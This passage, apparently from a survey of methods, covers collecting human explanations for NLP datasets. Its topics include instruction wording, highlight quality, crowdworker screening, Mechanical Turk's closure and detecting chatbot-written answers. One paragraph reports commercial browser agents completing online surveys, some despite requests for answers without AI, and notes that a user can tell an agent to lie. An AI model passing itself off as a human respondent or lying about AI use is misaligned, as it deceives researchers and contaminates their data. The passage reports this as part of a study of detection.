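| Parts that support | 32% | 24% | 30% | 17% |
| Parts critical for predicting | 38% | 27% | 36% | 19% |
| Words whose removal lowers confidence | 21% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
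| Parts that support, with minimal examples | 36% | 24% | 33% | 16% |
| Parts that support, with span examples | 45% | 28% | 38% | 24% |

On film reviews, adding span examples to the "parts that support" wording raised the share of words that workers marked from 32% to 45%. Under the "remove" instruction, workers marked 21%. The minimal examples, which were meant to keep highlights short, did not shorten them. Chiang and Lee found no meaningful pattern among the four vague wordings and suspect that workers took "word" and "part" to mean the same thing.

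Chiang and Lee measured agreement between workers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On film reviews, agreement was highest under the "remove" instruction, and worked examples did not improve it. Most of these findings did not hold for CoS-E, where agreement was generally high. Chiang and Lee suggest this is because its texts are shorter and people share common sense more than taste in films.

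Examples can therefore change what annotators mark without making them more consistent, which is a reason to use them cautiously. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a dataset for evaluating explanations, gave its annotators sample questions with correct answers but no sample explanations, to avoid biasing their idea of a good explanation. However, Chiang and Lee tested only highlights, and examples may affect free-text explanations differently.

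The wording also changed how well an automatic explanation method appeared to perform. Chiang and Lee trained BERT to classify film reviews and applied five methods that score each word's importance to the output. One, Integrated Gradients, adds up how sensitive the output is to each word as the input changes step by step from a blank to the real text. For each review, they selected the method's top-scoring words, taking as many as the three workers had marked on average, and calculated kappa between this selection and each worker's highlights. They kept the highest of the three values for each review and averaged these across reviews.

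Integrated Gradients scored 0.34 against the highlights from workers who had seen span examples, and 0.47 against those collected with the "remove" instruction. A simpler method, Gradient, scored 0.41 and 0.42. Gradient therefore agreed better with the first set of highlights and Integrated Gradients with the second, even though the model and reviews were the same. The procedure may explain part of the change, because longer human highlights also made the method select more words.

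Neither figure shows how accurately Integrated Gradients describes BERT. The "remove" instruction is precise, but it concerns the worker's confidence, not the model's. Occlusion, another of the five methods, hides one word at a time and measures the change in BERT's output, which is roughly what the workers had to imagine doing. Its agreement with the "remove" highlights was only 0.34, possibly because people and BERT depend on different words.

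### Sufficient and comprehensive highlights

Instructions also have to specify whether workers should mark just enough evidence to support the label (a sufficient highlight) or all of it (a comprehensive highlight). If a review uses the word "great" twice, marking one may be sufficient, but a comprehensive highlight needs both. The "remove" instruction works against comprehensiveness here, because deleting one "great" leaves the other, so a worker who takes the instruction literally may mark neither.

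Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, measured both properties by giving a model only part of a text. ("Rationales" in their title means highlights.) Let x be the text, ŷ the label the model gives it, α the highlight and 1 − α the rest of the text. Then

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x, α))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x, 1 − α))

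where p is the probability that the model assigns to ŷ. Suppose a model is 95% sure that a review is positive. If it is still 90% sure when it reads only the highlighted words, sufficiency is 0.95. If it is 40% sure when it reads everything else, comprehensiveness is 0.55.

Carton and colleagues applied these measures to human highlights from six datasets and found that the highlights often scored poorly. With RoBERTa, their most accurate model, comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5. In one case, sufficiency was only 0.005 because the annotator, checking a claim about when the album *No Way Out* came out, had not marked the album's title. In another, the annotator had good reason to mark "sits" in one sentence and "laying" in the other to support the label contradiction, but sufficiency was 0.002 because the model had not learned that the two conflict. A low score therefore doesn't prove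 that the instructions were bad.

Some low scores result from the form's design. In e-SNLI, annotators marked nearly 40% of the words in entailment pairs but only 16% in neutral pairs, where the form did not let them mark the premise. A reader can't tell from the hypothesis alone what the premise leaves open. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that these highlights were useful only as a step towards writing the free-text explanations, and advise against using insufficient highlights to develop or evaluate models.

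Researchers have also disagreed about whether e-SNLI's highlights are comprehensive. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of seven datasets with human highlights, lists e-SNLI's as comprehensive "more or less" by default. Carton and colleagues also expected them to be comprehensive, because they believed workers had to identify all the relevant words. Wiegreffe and Marasović disagree, because of the ban on premise words and because one reason was enough for a neutral or contradiction pair. The published rules support them. Wiegreffe and Marasović add that guessing comprehensiveness from a general description of how a dataset was collected is error-prone.

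In their view, a highlight must always be sufficient but needs to be comprehensive only for certain uses. One such use is evaluating a model designed to mark all its evidence, because the model would lose points for marking a second "great" that the annotator skipped. A team that expects to need comprehensive highlights should ask for them at the start. DeYoung and colleagues had to collect new ones for parts of three datasets because the existing highlights did not cover all the evidence.

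### When a template is a legitimate answer

Even after Camburu and colleagues had filtered out the templates, many explanations in e-SNLI still followed a formula. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) lists 28 common formulas, including "X is a type of Y" for entailment, "not all X are Y" for neutral and "X is the opposite of Y" for contradiction. In the same paper, a model trained on e-SNLI wrote explanations for the test items, and all but 2.6% of them contained one of these formulas or a negation.

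One of the original paper's peer reviewers thought its examples looked "very templated and lexical" and suspected that the explanations might reinforce annotation artifacts, which are patterns created by the way a dataset was collected. There is some evidence for this, since a network that read only the explanation chose the correct label 96.83% of the time. An explanation model could learn which formula goes with which label long before it learns to fill in the formula correctly.

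Camburu and colleagues replied in the 2019 paper that they had never required a formula and that the repetition was a natural consequence of the task. Wiegreffe and Marasović agree, and question the assumption that template-like explanations are uninformative. A simple fact, such as that a dog is an animal, can be worded in only a few ways.

A useful test from Camburu's thesis is whether a program could have generated the explanation. An explanation that only joins the two sentences with the word "implies" should be rejected, because a program could write it. A worker who writes "Dog is a type of animal" has to find the two words that matter and know how they are related, so that explanation should be accepted.

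The difference between them is small, however. In one of the examples Camburu and colleagues use to present their corpus, the premise is that a man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck, and the hypothesis is that a man is touching a truck. The worker's explanation is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it". This is very close to the forbidden "[premise] implies [hypothesis]", and it passes the filter mainly because the worker left out the orange vest.

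Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend a pilot study in which people explain some items freely. If the good explanations share a structure, the form should use it. For e-SNLI, the form might have two boxes for the key words and a menu of relations, such as "is a type of" and "cannot happen at the same time as". Workers would then spend their effort on the content, and a reviewer could check it more easily. The dataset's documentation should mention the structure, because anyone who trains a model on the corpus needs to know that the regularity came from the form.

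### What to fix in advance and what to publish

A team also has to decide whether workers will see the label before they write. The e-SNLI workers saw it. *e-SNLI-VE* (2020), which replaces the premises with photographs, had workers choose a label, highlight the words that led to their decision and then explain their own choice. *Social Genome* (2025), a dataset of questions about social interactions in videos, tried both designs on pilot groups. Knowing the correct answer made no difference to the detail, structure or coherence of people's reasoning, but the comparison doesn't show whether it changed the reasons they gave.

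If the form supplies the label, Wiegreffe and Marasović suggest asking workers whether they agree with it. An example from *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) shows why. The premise is that some wax models are on display in a museum, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. The original annotators all labelled the pair neutral. When a new group of at least ten people chose labels and explained them, almost a quarter of the weight went to entailment, with the explanation that museums usually attract many visitors. A worker who holds that view but must explain "neutral" has to guess at the other annotators' reasoning.

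The other rules are easier to settle after a pilot. They include which alternative answer the question names, how many reasons to require, whether to mark single words or phrases, whether to mark all the evidence, and which formulas to reject. The *Social Genome* team tried four rounds of instructions before the main study.

Once the corpus is finished, other researchers need the exact instructions, a screenshot of the form, the worked examples, the automatic checks and the grounds for rejecting an answer. They also need to know which rules were adopted for convenience. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that e-SNLI's documentation could explain that its creators required self-contained explanations but that a valid explanation need not be self-contained. Without such a note, a later team may mistake one project's choice for part of the definition of an explanation.

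Few early datasets met this standard. Chiang and Lee reviewed the seven datasets in ERASER and found details of the workers and their pay, but no detailed instructions, for the three whose highlights DeYoung and colleagues had collected. For the other four, including e-SNLI and CoS-E, they found instructions but nothing on worker qualifications or pay. A peer reviewer had asked Camburu and colleagues what they paid per explanation, but the published paper does not include the figure. By contrast, *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* reports pay of 60 cents per item, an hourly wage of $12 to $18 and an average of 29.3 items per annotator, and includes a screenshot.

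Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting on human annotation in general improved between 2018 and 2025 but remained uneven. Papers often left out how much annotators agreed and how the researchers resolved disagreements, especially when the annotators were evaluating models. Checklists help only if authors answer them fully. The NeurIPS conference uses one to ask whether a paper includes the full text of its instructions, any relevant screenshots and details of pay. *A³Bench* (2026), a video dataset, answers yes, but its justification refers to a description of the guidelines and does not mention pay.

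Releasing an anonymous worker ID with every explanation would also help. With those IDs, anyone could have quickly spotted the misprinted average of 860, and could now see how much of e-SNLI its most prolific workers wrote.

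## Choosing and screening annotators

Good instructions do not help if workers do not read them, and how often requesters approved a worker's past work is a poor guide to how carefully that worker will do a new task.

### What platform credentials are worth

Chiang and Lee ran their word-marking task with three groups of Mechanical Turk workers, who needed approval rates above 80%, 90% and 95% respectively. Every group received the same instructions, and Chiang and Lee expected each item to take about 40 seconds.

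| Approval rate required | CoS-E: average seconds per item | Film reviews: average seconds per item |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 22 | 71 |
| Above 90% | 30 | 27 |
| Above 95% | 52 | 30 |

On CoS-E, workers took longer as the requirement rose. On the film reviews, the group with the lowest requirement was the slowest on average, but that average is misleading because about a third of its members spent less than 30 seconds on an item and roughly another third spent more than 90. Chiang and Lee doubt that anyone can do decent work in under 30 seconds, yet the 90% group averaged only 27. Time is a weak measure of diligence in any case, because a worker may leave the page open while doing something else.

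Empty submissions are clearer evidence. Chiang and Lee warned workers on the form that they would reject any submission with no words marked. Even so, about 17% of the CoS-E submissions from the 80% group were empty. In the 95% group, about 1.7% of workers submitted empty answers. The size of the drop is unknown because the first figure is a share of submissions and the second is a share of workers.

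A stricter requirement did not get rid of other kinds of bad work. At all three levels, Chiang and Lee found workers who marked only the first word of a text, missed obvious evidence, or marked words apparently at random, including punctuation. Some workers with the Masters qualification also did consistently poor work.

The experiment is limited because someone with a 97% approval rate could have joined any of the groups, Chiang and Lee judged most of the work by eye, and marking words is easier than writing explanations. Still, it suggests that requiring a high approval rate screens out many people who ignore the instructions but doesn't identify those who will do the task well.

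In *Why They Link*, Lan, Aljebreen and Dragut (2026) tested 200 workers who held the Masters qualification by asking them why the writer of each of five tweets had included a link. Passing required at least four correct answers, and 57 workers failed. A requester who relied on the Masters qualification alone would have hired all 57, though some of them may simply have disagreed with the researchers, since the purpose of a link is open to interpretation.

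### Tests that requesters set themselves

Many teams now treat the platform's credentials as a minimum and add a test of their own. *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) did this for the workers who labelled, and where necessary corrected, sentence pairs that a language model had drafted and that were similar to those in e-SNLI. In *UNcommonsense Reasoning* (Zhao, Chiu and colleagues, 2023), workers wrote explanations of unlikely outcomes. For example, if Cameron hates his first taste of sushi but stays to eat more, a worker might explain that he does not want to disappoint his partner. *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) needed two groups, one to write explanations and one to rate them.

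| Team | Test | Workers tested | Workers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | Interpret the links in five tweets | 200 | 143 (72%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Write five explanations | 520 | 204 (39%) |
| Liu and colleagues | Label sentence pairs | 300 | 69 (23%) |
| Brassard and colleagues (raters) | Rate six explanations, then take part in trial rounds | 700 | 28 (4%) |

The candidates in the last two rows already had excellent records. Liu and colleagues required an approval rate of 98% and 10,000 approved HITs, and Brassard and colleagues required 99% and 5,000. More than three-quarters of Liu and colleagues' candidates still failed. The 4% in the last row understates how many candidates passed, because 201 of the 700 passed the initial test and the researchers then chose 28 of them.

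The best way to screen annotators is to have them write a few sample explanations. Zhao and colleagues had three researchers grade every trial explanation on whether it made the outcome more likely, followed naturally from the situation and left few gaps. Workers needed at least three good explanations out of five. Brassard and colleagues tested writers on questions that offer two possible causes or results of an event. Each candidate wrote explanations for one question, a second with the same two options but the opposite answer, and a third chosen at random. Because the first two questions have opposite answers, it is hard to pass by giving a stock argument for the same option both times. Brassard and colleagues hand-picked 397 writers this way and paid them 89 cents an explanation, or about $20 an hour.

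Raters gave a sample of the resulting explanations an average of 4.32 stars out of 5. A sample from COPA-SSE, an earlier corpus for the same set of questions, averaged 2.38. One of its worst entries, meant to explain why a boy recorded a television show he found interesting, reads "The result causes the record shut off." Screening doesn't account for all of the difference, because the new writers were also told to say what separated the two options, and the researchers deliberately took half of the COPA-SSE sample from its lowest-rated explanations.

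Brassard and colleagues required writers to be in Britain or the United States, but dropped this rule for raters because it was excluding skilled and motivated people. A team that tests annotators' work directly has less need for proxies such as location.

### Feedback and continued checks

Workers who pass a test may still become careless over thousands of items, or have a language model write their answers. Several teams therefore kept checking and advising their workers after hiring them.

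The best evidence for this practice comes from *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol for Difficult NLU Data* (2021), a randomised trial of ways to collect difficult question-answering data. In the most successful method, experts assessed workers' questions and gave them feedback, and the workers had to requalify as they went along. When other crowd workers assessed the questions, they agreed with each other much less than the experts did, and the questions became no harder. Asking workers to justify their answers in writing did not help on its own, at least without a reward for good justifications. The trial measured question difficulty, not explanation quality, but random assignment makes it stronger evidence about feedback than the experience of any single project.

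Liu and colleagues followed this advice. They reviewed annotations throughout the project, sent workers individual comments by email and wrote to the whole group about common difficulties. They dropped workers whose annotations were extremely careless and often discarded those annotations, but still paid for them.

Zhao and colleagues ran a group chat, gave personal feedback, and checked one explanation from every worker in each batch. They also used automatic filters. One of them tests whether an explanation is relevant to the situation:

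p(y | x, z) − p(y | z) > ε

Here x is the situation, y the outcome, z the worker's explanation and ε a small threshold. A language model supplies the probabilities. Suppose that Sydney is crying and people are applauding. The explanation "people are excited" accounts for the applause but has nothing to do with the crying, so adding the situation barely raises the probability of the outcome, and the explanation fails. The explanation "It's the end of Sydney's show" connects the crying to the applause.

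Zhao and colleagues also sampled five explanations from each worker at random. If more than two were poor, they disqualified the worker and deleted everything that person had written. They removed 22 people this way. The rule works best alongside other checks, because a worker who writes poor explanations half the time still has an even chance of passing.

### When researchers give up on the crowd

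In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) first had Mechanical Turk workers rate existing explanations for informativeness and clarity on seven-point scales. The workers were in the United States and had approval rates of at least 98% and 5,000 approved tasks. Their agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.139, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

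Huang and colleagues judged these ratings unreliable and hired graduate students instead. They showed eight candidates examples of low, moderate and high quality, then tested them on ten judgements and required nine correct answers. Two candidates failed the first time, and one of them failed again after more training. The remaining seven rated 300 explanations, with three people rating each one. Their alpha was 0.721, and the work took 30 hours and cost $450.

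The students had training and a test that the crowd workers did not, so the comparison doesn't show that crowd workers can't rate explanations. The 28 raters Brassard and colleagues chose also came from Mechanical Turk, and their alpha was 0.613 for overall quality and 0.570 on average across eight criteria. The two studies used different scales and explanations, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of the trouble in the first study came from relying on approval rates.

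High agreement among annotators does not prove that their ratings are right. Training teaches annotators to apply the same standard, and if that standard favors fluent but false explanations, they will agree that those explanations are better.

### Where task expertise helps

Screening finds careful people, but some tasks also require specialist knowledge. The ERASER collection shows how a team can match annotators to the task. According to details Chiang and Lee compiled, two fluent English speakers marked the evidence in film reviews. For reports of clinical trials, DeYoung and colleagues hired four medical professionals through the freelance marketplace Upwork. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they used Mechanical Turk workers with approval rates above 98% and more than 10,000 approved tasks.

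Specialists have also written explanations, as in WorldTree. Huang and colleagues note that experienced research assistants wrote those in Latent Hatred, a corpus of posts that express hatred indirectly. One annotator explained that a post implies that Black people blame white people. To write this, the annotator had to recognise an implication that the post does not state.

Asking candidates about their background is the cheapest way to find such people, but some may claim expertise they lack to get paid work. The medical professionals who worked on ERASER also had to pass a test. Testing makes sense even when a candidate's qualifications aren't in doubt, because a good doctor may still misunderstand what counts as evidence in an annotation task.

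Comparisons between researchers and crowd workers on the same items suggest that expertise matters less when the task requires only ordinary language skills. Lan and colleagues labelled 775 tweets themselves and found substantial agreement with the crowd's labels (Cohen's kappa = 0.793). However, they used only tweets on which at least four of the five workers had agreed, which excluded the 225 hardest cases.

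Liu and colleagues took 80 sentence pairs on which two workers had disagreed, and two of the researchers labelled each pair separately. The researchers agreed only 49% of the time. Liu and colleagues concluded that many of the pairs were ambiguous, so another opinion would not have settled them. If so, replacing the crowd with experts would have cost more without producing a more certain answer.

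Both comparisons concern labels. People who choose the same label may give very different reasons for it, so neither result shows that crowd workers explain as well as experts.

Annotators sometimes need more information rather than more expertise. Lan and colleagues showed workers 83 Twitter replies whose purpose had previously been unclear to them, this time with the surrounding conversation. The original five workers reached a majority on 80% of the replies, and five new workers did so on 78%. Nobody relabelled the replies without the conversation, so part of the improvement may be chance. But the new workers did about as well as the original ones, which suggests that inexperience with the task had not caused the difficulty.

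The same is true when the thing to explain is a model, because knowing how to do a task doesn't mean knowing how a model does it. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) trained a filter that withholds a prediction when the explanation for it is poor, and collected five human annotations for each of 1,050 machine-made explanations. People judge whether an explanation is satisfactory. A program estimates its faithfulness, which people cannot see, by testing whether the features it names are necessary and sufficient for the prediction.

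### The size of the pool

A drawback of strict screening is that it leaves fewer people to do the work. After the test, 62 workers contributed to WANLI. Two workers reviewed each of its 118,724 candidate pairs, or about 3,800 reviews per person. The 156 writers of UNcommonsense produced 41,711 explanations, or about 267 each.

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the repetition in large corpora to small pools of annotators, because workers who have to write a lot of text quickly tend to reuse a few strategies. Their own project used screening and feedback, but many workers' corrections still simplified the text and reintroduced familiar annotation artifacts. They therefore kept a correction only if both workers had thought the text needed one.

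A model can learn such habits along with the task. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) found in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* that models did better when given the writer's identity with each example, and that models could identify the most productive writers from the text alone. Models often did worse on examples by writers not represented in the training data. A test set by the same writers would hide this weakness, so Geva and colleagues recommend using different people for training and test data.

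An explanation model can learn a writer's habit, which readers may then mistake for a fact about the target model. Suppose one prolific worker always mentions the colour of people's clothes. Training usually gives every explanation equal weight, so this worker has far more influence than someone who wrote only ten explanations. The explanation model may then learn to mention clothes whether or not the target model used them.

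Counting the writers is not enough to assess this risk. If N workers write m explanations each on average, with a standard deviation of s, the chance that two explanations picked at random have the same author is about

(1 + (s/m)²) / N

For e-SNLI, N is 6,325, m is 86 and s is 403. The result is about 0.36%, the same as if 275 people had each written an equal share of the corpus. By this measure, e-SNLI's crowd is closer to UNcommonsense's 156 writers than it appears.

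When tasks are open to whoever accepts them first, the fastest writers tend to take most of the work. Zhao and colleagues limited this by dividing each batch evenly among their workers. Everyone had at least a week to finish their share before the remaining tasks were opened to the whole group. This approach takes longer and requires workers who will keep coming back.

### How often papers report expertise

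Anyone who reuses a corpus needs to know who wrote it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues report that 86.5% of the annotation tasks in their 2026 survey included information about annotators' expertise. This figure overstates how often papers described their annotators' background, because it also counts tasks that the survey judged to need no special knowledge, even if the paper said nothing about who did them. The survey's detailed counts are more informative.

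| Annotators' expertise | Tasks, 2018–2021 | Tasks, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 147 (19%) | 708 (37%) |
| Medium or mixed | 63 (8%) | 327 (17%) |
| Task needs no special knowledge | 448 (58%) | 613 (32%) |
| Could matter, but not stated | 108 (14%) | 253 (13%) |

Papers reported annotators' level of expertise for 1,245 of the 2,667 tasks (47%). Among tasks where expertise could matter, the share with no information fell from 34% in the earlier period to 20% in the later one. The share of tasks done by crowds also fell, from 47% to 25%. The survey's search terms favoured papers that discuss their annotators prominently, so reporting in other papers may be worse.

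The expertise categories are uncertain. "Medium" can mean students in a related field or people who merely say they have relevant experience. When members of the survey team classified expertise by hand, they chose the same category only 52% of the time, with an alpha of 0.353. Since they were academics with detailed instructions, their disagreement suggests that many papers describe annotators too vaguely for readers to tell how much the annotators knew.

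Papers report even less about how annotators were trained and how they divided the work. They mention training for only 19% of tasks and give the number of items per annotator for 23%. That number is an average, and readers also need the spread to tell whether a few people wrote most of a corpus.

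## Recruiting after Mechanical Turk's closure and detecting machine-written answers

This screening works only if a team can hire crowdworkers and those workers write their own answers. Mechanical Turk's closure took away the crowd that most teams had used, and chatbots had already made it hard to tell whether a person had written an answer.

### The closure

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026, according to a notice on the Amazon Mechanical Turk website, and closed the marketplace permanently on 30 September. Customers of SageMaker Ground Truth, Amazon's data-labelling service, and Augmented AI, its service for human review of model outputs, lost access to the same workers (Amazon Mechanical Turk closure page, 2026). Amazon mentioned "an assessment" but gave no specific reason (TechRepublic, *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*,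 2026). Existing customers can still use Ground Truth with their own staff or an outside vendor, but new customers can't join (AWS, *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*).

Researchers can no longer repeat or extend a Mechanical Turk corpus with the workforce that wrote it. A team adding explanations to e-SNLI has to recruit different people on a different marketplace, eight years later. If the new explanations are longer or better than the old ones, the change in workers, marketplace or date could be the reason. The team can measure the difference by having its new workers explain a sample of the original items.

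*Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) compared Mechanical Turk with Prolific, a marketplace aimed at researchers, by running the same video-rating test five times on each. Rating videos is simpler than writing explanations and leaves people less room to differ. The clips' average scores on the two platforms had a correlation of 0.94, but Prolific's participants gave significantly lower scores to videos with frozen frames.

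Amazon will keep transaction histories available until 28 January 2027, so teams that never published what they paid for explanations can look it up until then. The closure also makes the older corpora harder to replace. Workers wrote e-SNLI's explanations four years before ChatGPT appeared, and nobody can be as sure that people wrote the text collected since ChatGPT's release.

### Where the 33–46% estimate comes from

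*Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (The Next Web, 2026) repeated a claim that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had been using AI models for their tasks. The figure comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) and is based on 44 workers doing one task. Around 1 June 2023, they summarised abstracts of medical papers in about 100 words each, for a dollar a summary. They produced 46 summaries, not counting duplicates.

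Ready-made detectors did badly on these summaries. GPTZero recognised only six of ten that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT, so they trained their own classifier. They used the 16 abstracts and 128 summaries from an earlier run of the task as human-written examples, and 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote from the workers' instructions as machine-written ones. The classifier correctly labelled 99% of the examples held back from training.

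The range of 33% to 46% reflects two cut-offs. With a cut-off of 50% probability, the classifier labelled 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as machine-written, and with a cut-off of 98% it labelled 15 (33%). The 95% confidence intervals are much wider than this range, running from 31% to 61% for the higher estimate and from 20% to 45% for the lower one.

Keystroke records partly supported the classifier's labels. It labelled as human all five summaries that workers typed without pasting anything. Of 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract, it labelled ten as machine-written at the stricter cut-off. But five typed summaries are too few to show how often the classifier mislabels human writing as machine-written. Summarising is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, and Veselovsky and colleagues warned that their findings might not apply to other tasks.

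### Asking workers not to use chatbots

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task on Prolific in July 2023 for *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, this time with a co-author from Prolific. They estimated that about a third of 168 workers used a language model when the instructions didn't mention language models. They then randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the task. Some versions asked workers not to use a language model, either directly or by requesting a summary "in your own words". Some also made it harder to use one, by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste.

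| Request | No obstacle | Abstract as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Asking workers not to use a language model and making it harder to use one nearly halved the estimated use, but about one summary in six was still machine-written. When asked afterwards, only 11 of the 31 workers caught by stricter evidence, such as leftover text from ChatGPT's web page, admitted using a language model.

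Preventing workers from pasting text also removes one of the best clues to who wrote an answer. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, blocked pasting for 51 Mechanical Turk workers in a survey about drones and privacy. About 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and 14% sent no keystroke data, possibly because they had disabled the survey's recording code. Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% may have used a language model anyway. They advise researchers to allow pasting and record it.

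### Estimates since 2025

Xu and Malkin also ran the ordinary version of their survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged anyone who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten from elsewhere, pasted as many times as there were open questions, or admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Nobody knows how many of those flagged used a chatbot, because someone who drafts answers in another program would look the same.

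In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of 928 Prolific participants with their recorded keystrokes. About 9% submitted answers that those keystrokes could not have produced, despite measures to deter chatbot use.

The most direct evidence of how often online participants use ChatGPT in their submissions comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly, and matched them with those people's Prolific records. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of 712,930 submissions, with no detectable increase over more than three years.

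| Study | Platform and date | Evidence | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Text classifier | 33–46% of summaries |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, July 2023 | Text classifier | 33–35% of summaries |
| Asher and colleagues | Prolific, May–July 2025 | Keystrokes | About 9% of participants |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July–August 2025 | Pasting and self-reports | 8% of participants |
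| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, July–August 2025 | Pasting and self-reports | 83.7% of participants |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, December 2022–February 2026 | ChatGPT histories | 1% of submissions |

The 1% figure may be too low because most of the 408 people also used other AI services, whose records the researchers did not have. It may also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT regularly. It is an average over more than 127,000 studies of every kind, so the rate on writing tasks could be much higher.

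For an explanation corpus, the average rate of AI assistance matters less than which workers join the project. Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies. If one of those 21 wrote a tenth of a corpus, a large part of that tenth could be machine-written. Their approval rates would not reveal this, because researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, almost the same share as for the others. Sehgal and colleagues could confirm that 60 submissions with a payment decision had broken an explicit ban on AI, and researchers paid for all 60.

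An AI agent can also complete a study on its own, and estimates of how often this happens conflict. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Their detector flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less on every other platform. The flagged answers looked more like those of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, and outside researchers cannot test the detector.

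*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6% to 41% of online participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The studies used different tests, and a careless person may fail a test meant to detect AI, so it is too early to say which estimate is closer to the true rate.

### What machine-written text does to an explanation corpus

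Workers can easily use a chatbot to write explanations. In a task like e-SNLI's, a worker can paste in the sentences, label and instructions all at once, and the answer is only a sentence or two, rarely with a single correct version to check it against. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts text-heavy tasks in the highest-risk group. Highlights and ratings aren't safe either, since about half the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers.

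Ordinary quality checks may favour people who cheat. The participants Asher and colleagues flagged outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so someone who uses a chatbot for a qualification test may pass it easily.

The harm from machine-written answers depends on what the corpus is for. If the explanations only have to justify correct labels, a chatbot's may be as good as a worker's. Some teams deliberately give annotators model-written drafts, though they know which text came from the model. If annotators are supposed to explain why they chose a label, a chatbot's answer is a false record of their reasons. In either case, using a chatbot doesn't make the explanations more faithful to the target model, since it has no more information about that model than the worker did.

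Chatbot answers also make the corpus less varied. In the survey by Xu and Malkin, suspected chatbot answers had a median length of 31 words, compared with 12 for the rest. They covered more themes but were more alike, with an average semantic similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the rest. When asked how drone operators should handle their data, only 11% of the suspected chatbot users wanted it deleted, compared with 30% of the other participants.

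An explanation model trained on chatbot-written answers will pick up the chatbot's habits. If researchers then use the same corpus as a human standard for judging explanations, their scores will partly measure how much a model sounds like a chatbot.

### Checking how an answer was written

Software that examines only the finished text is a weak defence against machine-written answers. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, generated answers to three real surveys in several ways. Existing detectors readily caught simple uses of a language model, but did little better than chance when an agent imitated a whole respondent. A method that combined clues from the respondent's behaviour raised the average AUROC by 0.14 over the best existing detector. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random machine answer as more suspicious than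 a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Odd questions can also help detect machine-written answers. Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected chatbot users, 16 named a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153 participants. Most of the suspected chatbot users also called a red ball a "sphere" or "spherical", while the others usually said it was round.

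In February 2026, they gave the survey to three commercial browser agents. Gemini refused every time. Claude often completed the basic version but refused all 30 times when the survey asked for answers without AI. Perplexity completed seven of 30 surveys with that request. The agents identified themselves as AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. Newer agents may behave differently, and a user can tell an agent to lie, but a request for answers without AI and a question about AI use take almost no effort to add.

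A team collecting explanations could combine these measures with keystroke recording, after telling workers that it will record them. It should then review each worker's answers together, because a pattern across 50 explanations is stronger evidence than one suspicious sentence.

### Pay and rejected work

A suspicious answer doesn't prove that a machine wrote it, and a false accusation can cost someone their income. Xu and Malkin paid all participants $15 an hour, including those they suspected. They also found that 41% of their Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may indicate coordinated work. But in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), a former worker and organiser, describes security rules that could ban people for sharing an internet address, even with relatives in the same home. She also lists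 mass rejections of completed work and suspensions caused by faulty algorithms.

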